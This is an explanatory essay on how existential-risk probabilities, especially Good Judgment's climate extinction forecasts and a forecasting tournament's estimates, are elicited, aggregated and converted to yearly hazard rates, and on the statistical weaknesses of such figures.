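*Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022), from the forecasting company Good Judgment, fills part of the gap. The company asked superforecasters whether climate change would be a necessary cause of human extinction, even if other causes were also needed. One forecaster worked through the indirect routes, multiplying the chance that each danger causes extinction by the share of those cases in which climate change is essential. Nuclear war, for example, contributed 0.1% × 10%, or 0.01%. The sum over all dangers was 0.048% by 2100, about half of Ord's figure for climate change. Others pointed out that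 people already live in very different climates and that some would find a way to survive almost anything. Good Judgment adds that "societal collapse, however, is another matter", and gives the possibility of collapse as the forecasters' main reason for taking extreme warming seriously.

The tournament's definition of a catastrophe also leaves out most slow environmental damage, because at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, must die within five years. If failing harvests and heat killed that many people evenly over forty years, the deaths would not count. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history would qualify, since even the Black Death killed people over decades. The figures are therefore a better guide to sudden shocks such as nuclear war than to warming or the loss of soil.

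### Problems with asking experts

The statistician Steven Stern asks, in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), what such a figure means for an event that can happen only once. If a weather forecaster gives a one in six chance of rain on 600 different days, we can check whether it rained on about 100 of them, but we can't check a forecast of extinction that way. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will support the superforecasters' estimate of 1% only slightly more than the specialists' 6%, because the two estimates imply a 99% and a 94% chance of survival.

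Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that data on ordinary disasters can inform an estimate but are mostly unreliable for the most extreme disasters, which are the ones that matter here.

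Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. People who think extinction is likely have more reason to make a career of studying it, and the organisers recruited some of the specialists from that field. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a very similar global catastrophe at 30%, more than three times the superforecasters' figure.

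Wording can matter even more. In a survey of the public, people who had to answer in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the probability of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages did. A member of the institute's staff, commenting on the announcement, expected a much smaller effect among tournament participants, because they were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. Nobody had tested that, and even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

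The method of combining answers can also affect the estimate. Good Judgment's group estimate of the risk of extinction from climate change by 2100 was 1%. One person answered 10%, while nearly everyone else answered between 0 and 1%, and the median of those answers was 0.00055%, or about one in 180,000. For 2300, the group estimate was 3%, and one of the 26 forecasters answered 55%. If the 3% is a simple average, that one answer accounts for about two of the three percentage points.

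Agreement among many experts is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they read the same books and know one another's estimates. The average of 80 people's estimates has an error about a ninth as large as one person's if their errors are independent, but about 70% as large if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. These dangers have little in common technically, so a person's general outlook probably affects all three estimates.

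Ranking the dangers adds another distortion. Suppose that ten dangers each have a true chance of 0.1%, and that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will then usually be about thirty times too high, because the danger with the largest overestimate tends to rank first. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. It is a reason to distrust the figures at the top of Ord's table, for AI and engineered pandemics, more than the environmental ones. Likewise, the lowest estimates tend to be too low, so environmental damage may account for a larger share of the total risk than it appears to.

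### The case for using a number anyway

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster even if nobody can measure its probability. An official who refuses to give an estimate still decides which dangers are worth the money. A stated estimate at least lets other people see where they disagree and ask why.

These estimates are hard to use because they vary so widely. Suppose that a policy would remove a tenth of the extinction risk from climate change this century. If the risk is one in 1,000, the policy saves 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive, on average. At the 0.00055% median among Good Judgment's forecasters, it saves about 4,400. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that such estimates for AI should not guide governments at all. Climate policy depends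 much less on them, because cutting emissions also prevents heat deaths, crop losses and floods, which scientists can estimate far better. If those benefits alone justify a policy's cost, governments don't need an estimate of extinction risk to adopt it.

### Yearly rates and the natural baseline

If the hazard rate is constant, a probability *P* over *T* years corresponds to a yearly rate of

*h* = −ln(1 − *P*)/*T*

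The table applies this to several of the estimates, using a period of 78 years for the tournament. It compares them with one in 870,000, the upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the survival of the genus *Homo*.

| Estimate | Probability | Yearly rate | Multiple of the natural limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all causes | 1 in 6 | 1 in 550 | 1,600 |
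| Specialists, extinction | 6% | 1 in 1,300 | 700 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 1% | 1 in 7,800 | 110 |
| Ord, climate, nuclear war and other environmental damage | 0.3% | 1 in 33,000 | 26 |

Ord's figures include permanent collapse as well as extinction, so the comparison somewhat overstates how far they exceed the natural rate. But the superforecasters' estimate for natural dangers other than disease works out at about one in 1.8 million a year, or half the limit.

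If these rates never changed, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 380 years at Ord's overall rate, 5,400 years at the superforecasters' rate, and 23,000 years if Ord's three environmental entries were the only dangers. On the same assumption, the superforecasters' 9% risk of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity implies an even chance of at least one such disaster within about 570 years, and the specialists' 20% implies an even chance within about 240.
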